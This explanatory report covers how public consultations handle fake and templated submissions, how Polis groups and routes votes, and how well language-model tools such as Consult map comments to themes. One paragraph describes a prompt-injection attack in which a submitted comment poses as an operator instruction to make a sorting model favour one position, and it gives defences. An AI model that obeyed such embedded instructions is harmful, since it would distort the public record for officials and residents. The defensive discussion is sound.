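When one actor poses as many people, the convener should remove the extra entries because they express nobody's opinion. These include entries from invented respondents, as the British bots appear to have been, and entries that use real people's names without permission. Impersonating real people does additional harm because it attributes an opinion to someone who may hold the opposite view. It is also harder to detect because the name and address on the letter match a real resident, so the surest test is to ask that resident whether they sent it.

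In a template campaign, by contrast, each sender is a real person who has agreed to the message. An environmental charity or a trade body writes a letter, and its supporters add their names. When the UK consulted on plain packaging for cigarettes, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses came from campaigns, according to Maani and Gilmore. Merging these with the other 2,444 would have made the smaller group hard to notice, but discarding the campaign responses would have ignored several hundred thousand people.

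With template responses, a reasonable approach is to read the argument once and report the number of senders separately. A template adds one argument however many people send it, so a thousand copies should not produce a thousand entries in a table of themes. The number of senders shows how many people an organisation could mobilise, but not how many others agree. Clicking "send" takes little thought, as critics of templates say, but so does ticking a box, and officials count those answers.

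People also use AI to write down their own opinions. A resident who has dyslexia or speaks Polish at home may ask a chatbot to turn rough notes into a clear letter. The opinion is as genuine as one that a friend helped to write, so it deserves the same weight. But officials may still have to deal with long letters and invented references. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that Ireland's Commissioner, who decides appeals about access to official information, stopped taking appeals by email in 2026 for this reason. The office's spokesperson said it had no evidence of automated appeals. The problem was the quality of the text, and a shorter form can help with that without anyone having to judge who wrote it.

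The Philip Morris tool falls between a template campaign and personal use of AI. Real people sent the responses, but the company chose the menu of arguments and its software wrote a new version for each person. Officials used to recognise an organised campaign by its repeated wording. If every response is worded differently, a summary may make one company's case look like the independent conclusion of thousands of citizens. Customers had to answer the questions and submit the text, so DutchNews went too far in calling the results fake "citizen" responses. It would be fairer to report them as campaign responses and describe the tool that produced them. But if the tool added arguments the sender had not chosen, those arguments are not evidence of the sender's view.

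Finally, somebody may try to mislead the language model that sorts the submissions by writing a comment that the model may treat as an instruction from its operator, for example to give one position more prominence. An official who reads the comment might not notice the instruction, or might find it merely odd. A single such comment can do harm, and proof of identity does not prevent this because the sender can be a verified local resident. The convener has to make the analysis more robust by keeping instructions separate from submissions and having people compare the summary with a sample of the originals. Any sincere opinion in the comment should still count once.

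### What the defences catch, and whom they keep out

An unusually large number of responses is a reason to look more closely but proves little. An opinion piece in The Critic, a British magazine, made this point about an EU consultation on vape taxes. Campaigners had treated its 18,480 responses as suspicious, although the taxes would affect tens of millions of people. By comparison, an EU consultation on changing the clocks drew 4.6 million responses in 2018.

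Identity checks are the most direct way to stop fake respondents. If a council requires a national ID or a verified address, a script can't create 90,000 respondents. But tenants who criticise a landlord, or staff who criticise the council they work for, may not want their names next to their answers. Others lack the right documents or give up at the login page. The council also ends up with a file of residents' political opinions, which it must protect. It can reduce the risk of exposing them by having a separate body check each person's identity and issue an anonymous token, though participants then have to trust that the two bodies don't share records.

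Polis usually lets anyone with the link vote without opening an account. This makes it easy for thousands of people to try it on a phone, and it protects those with unpopular opinions. But one person using several browsers can appear as several participants, and a determined person could even create what looks like a separate opinion group.

That trade-off can be acceptable if the convener is looking for ideas, since a warning about a dangerous junction is just as useful if its author voted five times. It is a bad one if the convener plans to announce that "62% of residents agree". A convener can embed Polis in a website that has its own user accounts, but some people will leave when they see the login page, and they may differ from those who stay.

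Conveners who collect no information about respondents cannot check later whether the responses are genuine. Ireland's health department received 15,821 responses to a consultation on vaping in 2023 and 2024. It included anyone who ticked "resident of Ireland", and it could not identify any response as fraudulent because it had collected no identifying information, according to The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024). Technical records can also provide evidence. Britain's health department caught its bots using records of how the entries arrived. A convener can keep such records for a few weeks and then delete them, which is less intrusive than requiring a passport.

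One-time invitations avoid much of the problem. For the Market Street consultation, the council could post 5,000 letters to randomly chosen residents, each with a code that works once. A bot without codes can't enter, and a fraudster who got hold of 50 letters could cast only 50 votes. People outside the sample can't take part, so the council could also run an open website and publish the two results separately. A large gap between them would be a warning of possible fraud, but it could just as easily come from ordinary self-selection. A code also doesn't stop its owner from selling it or letting a chatbot fill in the form.

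Checks on timing and duplicates require no extra effort from participants, but they produce false alarms. With three questions and three possible answers to each, there are only 27 ways to fill in a form, so thousands of honest people will give identical answers. Students in a hall of residence or visitors to a library may share an IP address. A charity's newsletter can bring in hundreds of people within an hour.

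Suppose 4,000 real people and 400 bots respond to the Market Street consultation. A filter that catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 2% of the people will remove 360 bots and 80 residents. If there are only 40 bots, the same filter will remove 36 bots and the same 80 residents, so most of the entries it deletes will be genuine. The mistakes will fall mainly on certain people, such as those who depend on the library's computers. Before deleting anything, a convener could ask the flagged respondents to confirm their entries. In southern California, five out of 172 people replied, which suggests that not replying should not count as proof of fraud.

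AI-text detectors are a poor basis for removing comments. They make errors, and they can't tell whether a chatbot wrote a comment for a resident or for a lobbyist. A rule against AI-written text would exclude a resident with dyslexia who used a chatbot, but allow a paid campaign with human-written letters.

Closing an easy channel has drawbacks. At the Irish appeals office, one official doubted that requiring a web form would achieve much, since people could paste AI text into it. Another wanted exceptions for people who were not "tech savvy", and a colleague worried about accessibility. Appeals there also carry a €50 fee. A similar charge would make it prohibitively expensive for a bot operator to submit 90,000 entries, but it would also price many residents out of an ordinary consultation. Maani and Gilmore suggest limiting entries per IP address and using CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell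 people from programs. They add that these measures may make interference harder but don't remove the incentive for it.

Because every filter makes mistakes, a convener should report the result both with and without the suspect entries. If 10% of the entries are suspect and 60% of the others support a plan, support among all genuine participants is between 54% and 64%, whichever of the suspects were real. The plan has majority support across that range, so nobody needs to settle each case. The British health department published the number of entries it had rejected, but gave percentages only for the entries it kept. Readers learned only later, from Maani and Gilmore, that removing the flagged entries had reversed the result.

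Publishing both figures gives a successful spammer a number to quote, and it helps only when few entries are suspect. In the vaping consultation, the same calculation gives a range from about 19% to 95%, which is too wide to be useful. The 79.6% figure depends entirely on the evidence that the rejected entries were automated. That evidence looks strong, but it comes from a department whose policy was at stake, and the technical records that would let an outsider confirm it are still not public.

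## How can opinion-grouping software give a wrong picture of correct votes?

A council could invite a random sample, exclude every bot and still publish a misleading map of opinion, because the software that turns the votes into groups can misrepresent them. Polis is a good platform for checking this step because its code is public, its developers have published the method, and many conveners let anyone download the votes.

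In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) used those downloads to check the method on a large scale. Gelauff searched the web for Polis conversations, found usable data for 271, and analysed the 119 that had at least 100 voters and a clear start and end. These 119 conversations contain 6.9 million votes. They are not a random sample, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of them, so the percentages may not hold for Polis in general.

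### How Polis turns votes into groups

Polis's developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, explain in *Polis* (2021) that the calculation begins with a table of votes, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as 1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. The table is sparse, meaning that most cells are empty. In a 2015 Taiwanese conversation about Uber, participants submitted 197 statements, but the average participant voted on only about 5% of them (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, 2023).

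When a participant hasn't voted on a statement, Polis fills the gap with the average vote on that statement. Suppose 40 of the Market Street participants vote on "Lorries may deliver before 10 a.m.", and 30 agree while 10 disagree. If agreeing counts as 1 and disagreeing as −1, the average is 0.5, so the software enters 0.5 for the other 3,960 people. It uses these values to position people on a map, but not to count how many agree.

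The software also leaves out most people who cast fewer than seven votes, because they would cluster in the middle of the map. Close to 2,000 people took part in the Uber conversation, and 1,238 remained after the developers applied this rule and dropped the statements that moderators had rejected. In Gelauff's collection, a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and few came back for another.

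The next step is principal component analysis (PCA), which treats each participant as a point in a space with one axis for every statement. PCA finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread. These become the axes of a flat map. In the Uber conversation, the first axis separated Uber's supporters from its opponents and captured 22% of the variance, a measure of the total spread. The second captured 6.2%. The map therefore left out nearly 72% of the variation in the table, and two people who appeared side by side could still disagree about a lot.

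People who answered few statements end up near the centre because the software fills in their missing votes with averages. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number the person voted on. Someone who answered 15% of the statements moves out to 2.6 times the original distance, while someone who answered 93% barely moves. Small and colleagues call the correction "somewhat ad hoc". It treats a person's early votes as typical of the rest. But Polis tends to show people the most divisive statements first, so the correction can push new participants too far out.

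The software then sorts the points into groups by k-means clustering, where k is the number of groups. It starts with k centre points, then repeatedly assigns each participant to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average position of its members, until the groups stop changing. Polis first makes up to 100 small clusters, mainly to save computing time, and then combines them in four separate ways, into two, three, four and five groups. It chooses among these four results using the silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other group.

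Votes arrive over days or weeks, so Polis repeats the whole calculation many times. Each update starts from the axes and centres of the previous one, which saves time and keeps the map from jumping about while people are looking at it. To keep the display stable, Polis also changes the number of groups only after a new number has fit best in four updates in a row. If three groups begin to fit best only three updates before the Market Street consultation closes, the final report will still show two.

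### Why the number of groups is fragile

Polis never tests whether the participants form a single group. The silhouette coefficient can't test this because it compares a person's own group with another one. If everyone broadly agrees, the points form one cloud and k-means splits it in two. Finding "two opinion groups" is therefore not evidence that opinion is divided, although officials and journalists often report the number of groups first.

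Two groups is also the most common result. Gelauff tested how much the chain of updates matters by taking the final votes from 112 conversations and choosing the number of groups from scratch, again from two to five.

| | Two groups | Three groups | Four groups | Five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | 85 (74.6%) | 20 (17.5%) | 6 (5.3%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Recomputed from the final votes (112 conversations) | 70 (62.5%) | 15 (13.4%) | 15 (13.4%) | 12 (10.7%) |

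The number of groups changed in 42 of the 112 conversations, rising in 33 and falling in nine. Twelve of the recomputed results are at the maximum of five groups, so a higher limit might have produced still more.

The comparison shows that the reported number of groups depends partly on the order in which the votes arrived. Chance in the calculation matters much less. When Gelauff repeated the grouping from six random starting points in each of 180 conversations, the results were identical in 97.8% of cases. Neither the reported nor the recomputed count has been shown to be right, and Gelauff does not claim that the recomputed numbers are better. A fresh calculation has the advantage of using all the votes at once, but a fourth or fifth group that appears only at the end may be a passing pattern of the kind the four-in-a-row rule is meant to suppress.

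Outsiders can't reproduce the published groups either. The downloadable files include the final votes and groups, but not the earlier states of the calculation or when the software updated them. Gelauff could not meaningfully recover the published groups from these files, and also ran into several bugs in the code. A shopkeeper who doubts the Market Street report could recount the votes on any statement, but could not check why the software had put her in group B.

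Polis ranks statements for its list of common ground by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, so the ranking depends on how the software groups voters, even though the overall percentage who agreed with each statement does not. Suppose that 80% of each of two groups want more benches on Market Street and 79% of each want more trees. Leaving aside a small adjustment for low vote counts, benches score 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.640 and trees score 0.624, so benches come first. Now suppose the software splits one group into equal halves, and benches have 100% support in one half and 60% in the other. Benches now score 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.480. If support for trees is 79% in all three groups, trees score 0.493 and move ahead, although nobody has changed a vote. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, make the general point that the choice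 of groups strongly affects which comments this sort of ranking brings forward.

Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, points out that PCA was not designed for yes-or-no data and that filling in missing votes with averages may be crude. K-means minimises the total squared distance between people and the centres of their groups, which can leave some individuals far from their group's centre. For example, it will still put a wheelchair user in either the shopkeepers' or the cyclists' group, even if their votes match neither.

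The groups can still be useful despite these objections. In Taiwan, the main axis matched an already well-known conflict between Uber and the taxi trade, and the 22% it captured is far more than one axis would capture if the nearly 100 statements were unrelated. Most reasonable methods will probably find a division that strong. The risk of a wrong picture is greater when the division is weak or the convener has no outside knowledge to compare it with.

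### Which statements participants get to see

Through routing, the software also influences which votes exist in the first place. Polis draws the next statement at random, but some statements have a much better chance than others. The rule gives each statement a priority:

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here S is the number of votes the statement has received, including passes. If A of them are agree votes and P are passes, a = (A + 1)/(S + 2) and p = (P + 1)/(S + 2) are the rates of agreement and passing, with a small adjustment for low counts. E, the extremity, is the statement's distance from the centre of the map, so it is large for statements that separate people. The last factor raises the priority of new statements. It is 9 for a statement with no votes, 3 after ten votes, and close to 1 after many. A statement's chance of appearing next is its priority divided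 by the total priority of all statements still available to the participant.

Suppose two statements have ten votes each and the same extremity. If everyone agreed with the first and disagreed with the second, their values of a are 11/12 and 1/12. The remaining factors are equal, so the first statement is 11 squared, or 121, times as likely to appear next. After 30 votes each, it would be 31 squared, or 961, times as likely. Passes lower a statement's priority even more than disagreement does. A statement on which all ten people passed would have 1/14,641 of the priority of the one everyone agreed with.

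This design is defensible if the aim is to find common ground without wasting people's time, but it gives the earliest voters a lot of power over what later voters see. If the first ten people to consider "Keep Market Street open to delivery vans" are cyclists who reject it, few of the shopkeepers who arrive the following week will get to vote on it. A pass may mean that a statement is badly worded, and *Comment Routing*, part of The Computational Democracy Project's official documentation, acknowledges a debate about whether expert opinions also attract passes because of their technical terms. *Semi Randomly*, in the same documentation, notes that any accepted statement may appear to any participant, to ensure an even spread of votes, but with odds of 121 to 1 the spread can be very uneven.

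How much this matters depends on the length of the list. Some conveners release few statements beyond the ones they wrote, so participants can reach the end. Gelauff estimates that the median participant answered 93% of the available statements in these conversations and 15% in open-ended ones, where the list keeps growing. Participants in both spent about four minutes in the first session, and those with a short list cast somewhat more votes (a median of 34 against 24). The percentages are approximate because the files don't record when moderators released each statement.

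When people answer only 15% of the statements, the software has little basis for comparing two individuals. The median open-ended conversation had 208 statements. If two people each answer a random 15% of them, they will both have answered only about five of the same statements, and the software has to infer the rest of their similarity from other people's votes. The median conversation with a short list had 85 statements, and two people who each answer 93% of those will have about 74 in common.

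The people who vote on a low-priority statement may also be unusual. Participants who leave after ten votes have probably seen mostly high-priority statements, so the percentage agreeing with a low-priority one may mainly reflect the opinions of the most persistent participants. Statements written later also get no votes from people who came early and didn't return.

A short list solves the problem of gaps, but it gives the convener more control over what people can vote on. Someone has to keep most of the participants' own ideas off the list, or release them too late for others to see. Many ideas also go unseen in open-ended conversations. Participants in these submitted 31,948 statements in total, and fewer than half received a vote from anyone except the author. A few huge conversations account for much of this. In the median conversation, 88% of statements received a vote from someone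 other than the author.

Showing every statement equally often may not solve the problem. Halpern and colleagues prove that a system that chooses its questions without looking at earlier votes would, in the worst case, need an impractical number of voters to guarantee every sizeable group a place in the summary. They propose steering new participants towards statements that look promising, and prove that the resulting list will be fair. Polis also steers participants, but without such a guarantee, and Small and colleagues describe its weights as "somewhat ad hoc and heuristic". In 2025 the Polis developer colinmegill suggested choosing 30% of statements to match topics the participant cared about, 30% for their global importance and 30% by the existing rule, but said the right ratio would need testing.

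### Coding faults, and traps for analysts

Polis's developers chose and described the limit of two to five groups and the preference for popular statements, but the code has also contained mistakes. According to Gelauff, from March 2025 to July 2026 a bug gave every available statement the same chance of appearing. The Bowling Green consultation ran in February and March 2025, so the bug may have affected its later part, depending on which version of Polis its server ran.

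It is hard to say whether the bug did harm. It removed the 121-to-1 advantage of popular statements, which some conveners would have welcomed, and Polis had deliberately given statements equal chances until January 2018. But it also removed the boost for new statements, so those submitted late probably collected fewer votes than they should have. Any report from those 16 months that describes the usual weighting is wrong about how Polis chose which statements to show participants. Gelauff suggests using the period as a natural experiment, if researchers can establish which conversations the bug affected.

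An older bug, which Small and colleagues disclosed in 2021, weakened the correction that moves people with few votes outwards. The software counted statements rejected by moderators as if the participant had voted on them. Suppose moderators reject 100 of 200 statements, and a participant votes on 25 of the remaining 100. The correction should be √(100/25), or 2. The software would count 125 of 200 statements as answered and use √(200/125), or about 1.26, which leaves the person too close to the centre. The correction became weaker for everyone as moderators rejected more statements.

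The data can also mislead an analyst even when the code works properly. Polis's database stores agree as −1 and disagree as 1, but the downloadable files reverse the signs. An analyst who confuses the two will report that 80% oppose a statement that 80% support. The error is easy to miss because reversing every vote leaves the distances between people unchanged, so the groups look normal even though their positions are reversed.

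The downloads also include votes that the software did not use when it formed the groups. Gelauff counted 180,944 votes on statements that moderators later rejected, and 89% of these came from participants other than the statement's author. The rest were agree votes that Polis recorded automatically for the authors, on the assumption that people agree with what they write. Authors cannot vote on their own statements.

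The assumption that people agree with the statements they write is usually reasonable, but someone may write down an opponent's argument to see how others respond. Gelauff predicted each author's view from their earlier votes and from patterns in other participants' votes. About half of the 14,105 statements written by participants had enough data for a prediction, and for 18.5% of those, the author was predicted to disagree. Some of these predictions must be wrong, since people's opinions don't always follow the usual pattern, so 18.5% is not the rate of false votes. The damage is limited because only 15.8% of participants wrote statements, and one vote hardly matters on a statement with 200 votes. On a statement with four votes, though, the author's automatic vote is a quarter of the total.

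### Would another method summarise the votes better?

Researchers have proposed methods that don't sort people into groups. Halpern and colleagues treat choosing statements for a summary as electing a committee. Suppose a report has room for five statements, and 51% of participants support one set of statements while 49% support another. The five most popular statements will all come from the majority's set. Polis reduces this problem by also listing the statements typical of each group, but this solution depends on the groups being right.

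Proportional approval voting deals with the problem by giving less weight to each additional statement a participant supports. Each participant adds 1 point to a list for the first statement on it that they support, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. A list of five statements from the majority's set scores an average of 0.51 × 2.28 = 1.16 points per participant. A list with three from the majority's set and two from the minority's scores 0.51 × 1.83 + 0.49 × 1.5 = 1.67, so the mixed list wins. The method also guarantees justified representation, which means that if at least a fifth of the participants all support the same statement, the winning list of five must include something that at least one of them supports.

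That guarantee is weak in theory, since a single satisfied member is enough, but it seems to help more in practice. When Revel and colleagues applied it to online discussions of campus protests, more people supported at least one statement on the list, and the quality of the selected comments did not fall. The convener doesn't have to decide how many groups exist but still has to choose the length of the list.

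Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, compared Polis's summary with summaries from two other methods, one based on committee elections and one based on argumentation theory, in a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample. Participants judged how well the summaries represented their concerns, and the election-based method consistently did better than Polis. Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues, in *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions*, describe an argumentation-based method that looks for points of view that are both widely supported and free of internal contradictions.

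This is good evidence that at least one other summary makes people feel better represented than Polis's does. It doesn't show which summary is most accurate, because people can feel well represented by a list that leaves others out. Venkat also cautions that the winning method needs more theoretical work before it is fully ready for real deliberations.

### How to check a result before using it

Gelauff could find the routing bug only because Polis's code is public. If a council uses a closed commercial product, it depends on the vendor to notice such a fault and admit it. Public code helps most when the convener also records which version ran. The platform's name doesn't identify the calculation used, since Agora and the Finnish service Voxit once used Polis's own calculation and have since moved to a separately written program.

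While the conversation is open, the convener should also log the settings, the time of every moderation decision and recalculation, and which statements each participant saw. If the software also stored each statement's chance of appearing, a statistician could partly correct for uneven exposure by giving more weight to votes on statements that people rarely saw.

After voting closes, an analyst should group the participants again from the complete votes, after removing rejected statements and statement authors' automatic votes and checking the vote signs against a statement whose result is obvious. One way to test whether there are any groups to find is to shuffle the votes on each statement among the people who voted on it, which destroys any link between a person's answers, and then run the software again. If the shuffled votes produce groups that look just as distinct, the original result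 is little evidence of real groups.

Comparing several methods shows which findings the council can rely on. The analyst might try two, three and four groups, a different minimum number of votes, and an election-based list. If benches and trees swap places but stay near the top, the council can treat both as popular, but it shouldn't call benches the favourite. The convener should choose the comparisons before seeing the results, because otherwise it could pick whichever grouping suits its policy.

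When someone finds a fault, the developer should publish the affected dates and versions, and conveners should attach a correction notice to their reports. If the fault is in the grouping, the notice can include recalculated results. The routing bug is harder to correct because a rerun can't supply the votes people would have cast on statements they never saw. For this bug, the notice should explain how the software actually chose the statements and list those that received few votes.

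## How faithfully do language models sort and summarise what people wrote?

Software can count votes directly, but a person or a model has to interpret written answers before they can be counted. When a language model interprets 50,000 answers, officials may never read most of them, so they depend on the model to interpret what people meant correctly.

### How a model turns comments into themes

Consult, the UK government's tool, draws up its list of themes in several steps. *Consult*, a record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes an early version that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The software first adds background to the consultation question, and the model marks each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. The model then lists the topics in one batch of responses at a time, merges these lists, and rewords any topic that expresses a position.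 Officials edit the resulting themes. The model then matches responses to the approved themes, and can assign a response to several themes or to none.

The model can't assign a comment to a theme that is missing from the list. If nobody puts "deliveries" on the Market Street list, even a model that maps perfectly will place the shopkeepers' 180 comments under another theme or under none.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports a test of how well a similar tool generates themes. The department built this tool with the Alan Turing Institute, using Google's Gemini models. People had already listed 165 themes across 11 questions. Working independently, the tool found 124 of them (75%), ranging from 57% to 85% on individual questions. Half of the tool's themes matched nothing on the people's lists. Some may have been invented, but others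 may have been real themes that the people had missed or thought unimportant. A second language model decided which themes matched, and it made mistakes too.

Human review is supposed to find the missing quarter. The department gives its officials a calculator that estimates how many responses to read. For 15 themes that each appear in at least 5% of responses, the estimate is a random sample of 120, which has about a 95% chance of including every theme. But a sample of that size has a 30% chance of missing a theme that appears in only 1% of responses. The tool therefore also searches for rare points that may matter for policy, which the department calls "golden insights".

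Reviewers can also lose themes that the model found. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, where reviewers marked 14% of responses as "Other", partly because the approved list of themes lacked one they needed. The reviewers used that label 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. When the reviewers went back to these responses, they often found that the model's original long list had covered them. They advised other departments to trust the first list more and change it less.

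### Computing an F1 score

Evaluators usually measure mapping with the F1 score. Suppose a reviewer assigns themes A and C to a comment and the model assigns only A. The model found one of the reviewer's two themes, so its recall is 0.5. The reviewer also chose the only theme the model assigned, so its precision is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 / (1/recall + 1/precision) = 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67

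An ordinary average would give 0.75. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower number, so a model can't score well by assigning every theme to every comment. If the reviewer chose two of ten themes for a comment, a model that assigned all ten would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33.

The evaluators average the F1 scores of individual responses, so a long letter counts no more than a short one. But rare themes hardly affect the average. Suppose all of 1,000 comments mention cost, and 20 also mention wheelchair access. A model that always finds "cost" but never finds "wheelchair access" will score 0.67 on those 20 comments and 1 on the rest. Its average is 0.993, even though its results leave out wheelchair users' main point.

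### Consult's scores in three consultations

The largest test took place in 2025, when the Department for Work and Pensions ran Pathways to Work, a consultation on reforms to health and disability benefits. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to the consultation's 17 questions. Reviewers saw each response with Consult's themes already ticked and could add or remove ticks.

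In the first phase, two people independently reviewed each of 17,000 responses and chose identical themes for 65% of them. The F1 between the two reviewers was 0.710. In the second phase, one person reviewed each of another 70,738 responses. The reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73%, and the F1 between Consult and the reviewer was 0.816. The incubator concluded that Consult's mapping was at least as good as a human process.

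The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports two scores for the water industry review because two groups of reviewers checked the tool. *Insights*, the incubator's online list of evaluations, also reports how often those reviewers made no changes.

| Consultation | F1, Consult and reviewer | F1, two reviewers | Responses left unchanged |
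|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish government, cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81 (from an earlier consultation) | 60% |
| Independent Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | 64–69% |
| Pathways to Work | 0.816 | 0.710 | 73% |

The government's announcement also reports that, in the water review, Consult agreed with at least one group on almost 83% of responses, while the two groups agreed with each other on only 55%. This comparison favours the tool, because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other. The fair figure to compare with the 55% is the tool's 64–69% in the table.

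Consult sorted the water responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The Independent Water Commission (2025) says it used the tool on answers that followed its questionnaire, while policy experts read long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities in full and analysed them individually. Any mapping errors would therefore have mainly affected ordinary members of the public.

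The incubator also tested whether differences between Consult and its reviewers would change the ranking of themes. In the Pathways consultation, themes moved by half a place on average, and only four of 140 moved more than two places. The test left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question, which is sensible because one or two extra mentions can move a rare theme several places. But on a question with 5,000 responses, a concern that 240 people raised could disappear without affecting the test.

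Small changes at the top of a ranking can matter too. On one Scottish question, Consult ranked theme A first with 318 mentions and theme B second with 277. After the reviewers' corrections, B was first with 329 and A second with 250. Makinson and colleagues consider the effect on the rankings negligible, and no theme on that question moved more than one place, but a minister who asked for the public's main concern would have received a different answer.

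### What happens when reviewers see the tool's answer first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. A reviewer who would never have thought of filing a comment under "dignity" might leave that box ticked because the label seems reasonable. Reviewers can also overlook a missing theme more easily when the list looks finished.

In the second phase, the Pathways reviewers added themes 19,047 times and removed them 6,498 times, so they were not approving everything. The median review took 19 seconds, which is enough to read a short answer and look down a list of themes, but leaves little time to think about the answer from scratch.

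Anchoring also affects the comparison between reviewers, because both started from Consult's themes. Suppose a tool labels 100 comments and two officers each correct a different 27. The tool then matches each officer on 73 comments, but the officers match each other on only 46. This would happen whether the tool's labels were excellent or mediocre, because both officers started from those labels and changed different ones. Consult was closer to the reviewers than they were to each other, but this is therefore weak evidence that it is as good as a person.

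The water review shows this pattern. The two groups left Consult's suggestions unchanged for 64% and 69% of responses, and at least one group matched Consult on 83%, so both must have matched it on about 50%. The groups agreed with each other on 55%. In most of those cases they had both accepted Consult's suggestion, and they agreed on a different answer for only about 5% of all responses.

In the Pathways evaluation, the two scores also come from different phases, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes in between. The incubator separately evaluated responses to a campaign. In the first phase, Consult's F1 on these was about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, Consult scored 0.86. The incubator calls the results "sufficiently encouraging" but doesn't explain the jump. Better themes may have caused part of it, or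 the second set of reviewers may have been more willing to accept what they saw. Either way, the 95% confidence interval for the main result, 0.813 to 0.818, is misleadingly narrow because it accounts only for chance in which responses were selected.

Reviewers in these evaluations may accept labels they would not have chosen themselves, and only a blind test, in which people label the responses without seeing the tool's answer, can measure how often that happens. A label that an expert is content to leave in place may still be good enough, because mapping is subjective and a comment may have several acceptable sets of themes. The low scores in the first campaign phase also show that reviewers will reject labels they dislike.

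DSIT's record describes an early, apparently blind test of Consult. Two policy advisers labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior colleague decided the correct answers. The advisers matched the senior colleague's themes 70–73% of the time, while Consult matched them 62% of the time. The advisers also made procedural slips, such as skipping a response, in about 2.5% of cases, and Consult made none.

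### How much does seeing the answer matter?

The Department for Transport evaluated its tool with both blind and non-blind tests. In the blind test, people had labelled about 9,100 responses to 11 questions without seeing the tool's output. In the non-blind test, social researchers corrected the tool's labels for 720 responses to seven questions from live projects.

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
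|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, all 11 questions | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Blind, three questions that the department's own researchers had labelled (average) | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Non-blind, seven questions | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The blind and non-blind scores differ by 0.18. Anchoring can't explain all of this, because the two tests used different questions. Crowd workers labelled most of the blind responses, and a theme counted only if two out of three workers chose it, which left fewer correct labels for the tool to match. If the comparison includes only the department's own researchers, the difference falls to 0.11. Upgrades to the tool before most of the live tests may explain part of the remaining difference.

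Seeing the answer therefore probably raises F1 by about 0.1, possibly less. If the same were true of Consult, its 0.816 on the Pathways responses would correspond to a blind score of around 0.7. This is a rough guess, because the tools and reviewers differ.

Nearly all the difference is in precision, as one would expect if people tend to leave plausible labels in place. When people chose themes without seeing the tool's labels, they left out many that it had assigned, but they removed very few when they could see its labels. The 6,498 removals in the Pathways evaluation may therefore understate how many unnecessary labels Consult had added.

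Two small comparisons, of 50 responses each, measured how closely researchers agreed with each other and with the tool on the same question. Both used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. For a question from a national transport consultation, where the researchers worked blind, kappa was 0.77 between researchers and 0.60 between the researchers and the tool. For a question to residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine, where the comparison used corrected labels, kappa was 0.75 between researchers and 0.92 between the researchers and the tool.

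The tool did better in blind tests with crowd workers. On all eight of their questions, it agreed with the workers slightly more than they agreed with each other, by 0.02 to 0.05 on a similar kappa scale. It seems about as reliable as an ordinary paid labeller. On one question, it agreed with trained researchers less than they agreed with each other, but 50 responses are too few to be conclusive.

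Blind labels are also better for detecting bias against particular groups. In the Pathways evaluation, Consult's F1 was about the same for people who reported a disability or health condition (0.819) as for those who did not (0.815). But if Consult missed a point that disabled people often make and the reviewer overlooked it too, the response would still receive a perfect score. The Department for Transport used blind labels for 3,612 answers and found no consistent disadvantage by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or main language. However, it recruited participants through an online platform, and only seven had no formal qualifications and only 11 were aged 70 or over. The sample probably included few people who struggle to write a clear answer.

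All these results apply to the versions of the tools that were tested. The department had to rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests when it changed models, because small changes in wording affected the results. Current models are stronger than those of 2024 and 2025 and may well map themes better, but a convener can't assume an old score still applies.

### Which opinions do summaries leave out?

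In theme mapping, the model processes every response, even if it assigns no theme to some of them. But a summary has to leave out most of what people wrote, so the model also selects which opinions to include.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured how well language models' summaries represent minority opinions. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had five language models write 750 summaries of them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated, among other things, how well a summary represented it. Rating every summary against every opinion by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used these ratings to train a small model as a judge. The judge scored summaries by 18 language models on a scale from 0 to 1.

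To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than the others. The difference was as much as 0.08 points on a question about tariffs and about 0.02 on one about how AI changes people's lives. For comparison, the best and worst models' overall scores differed by less than 0.1 points.

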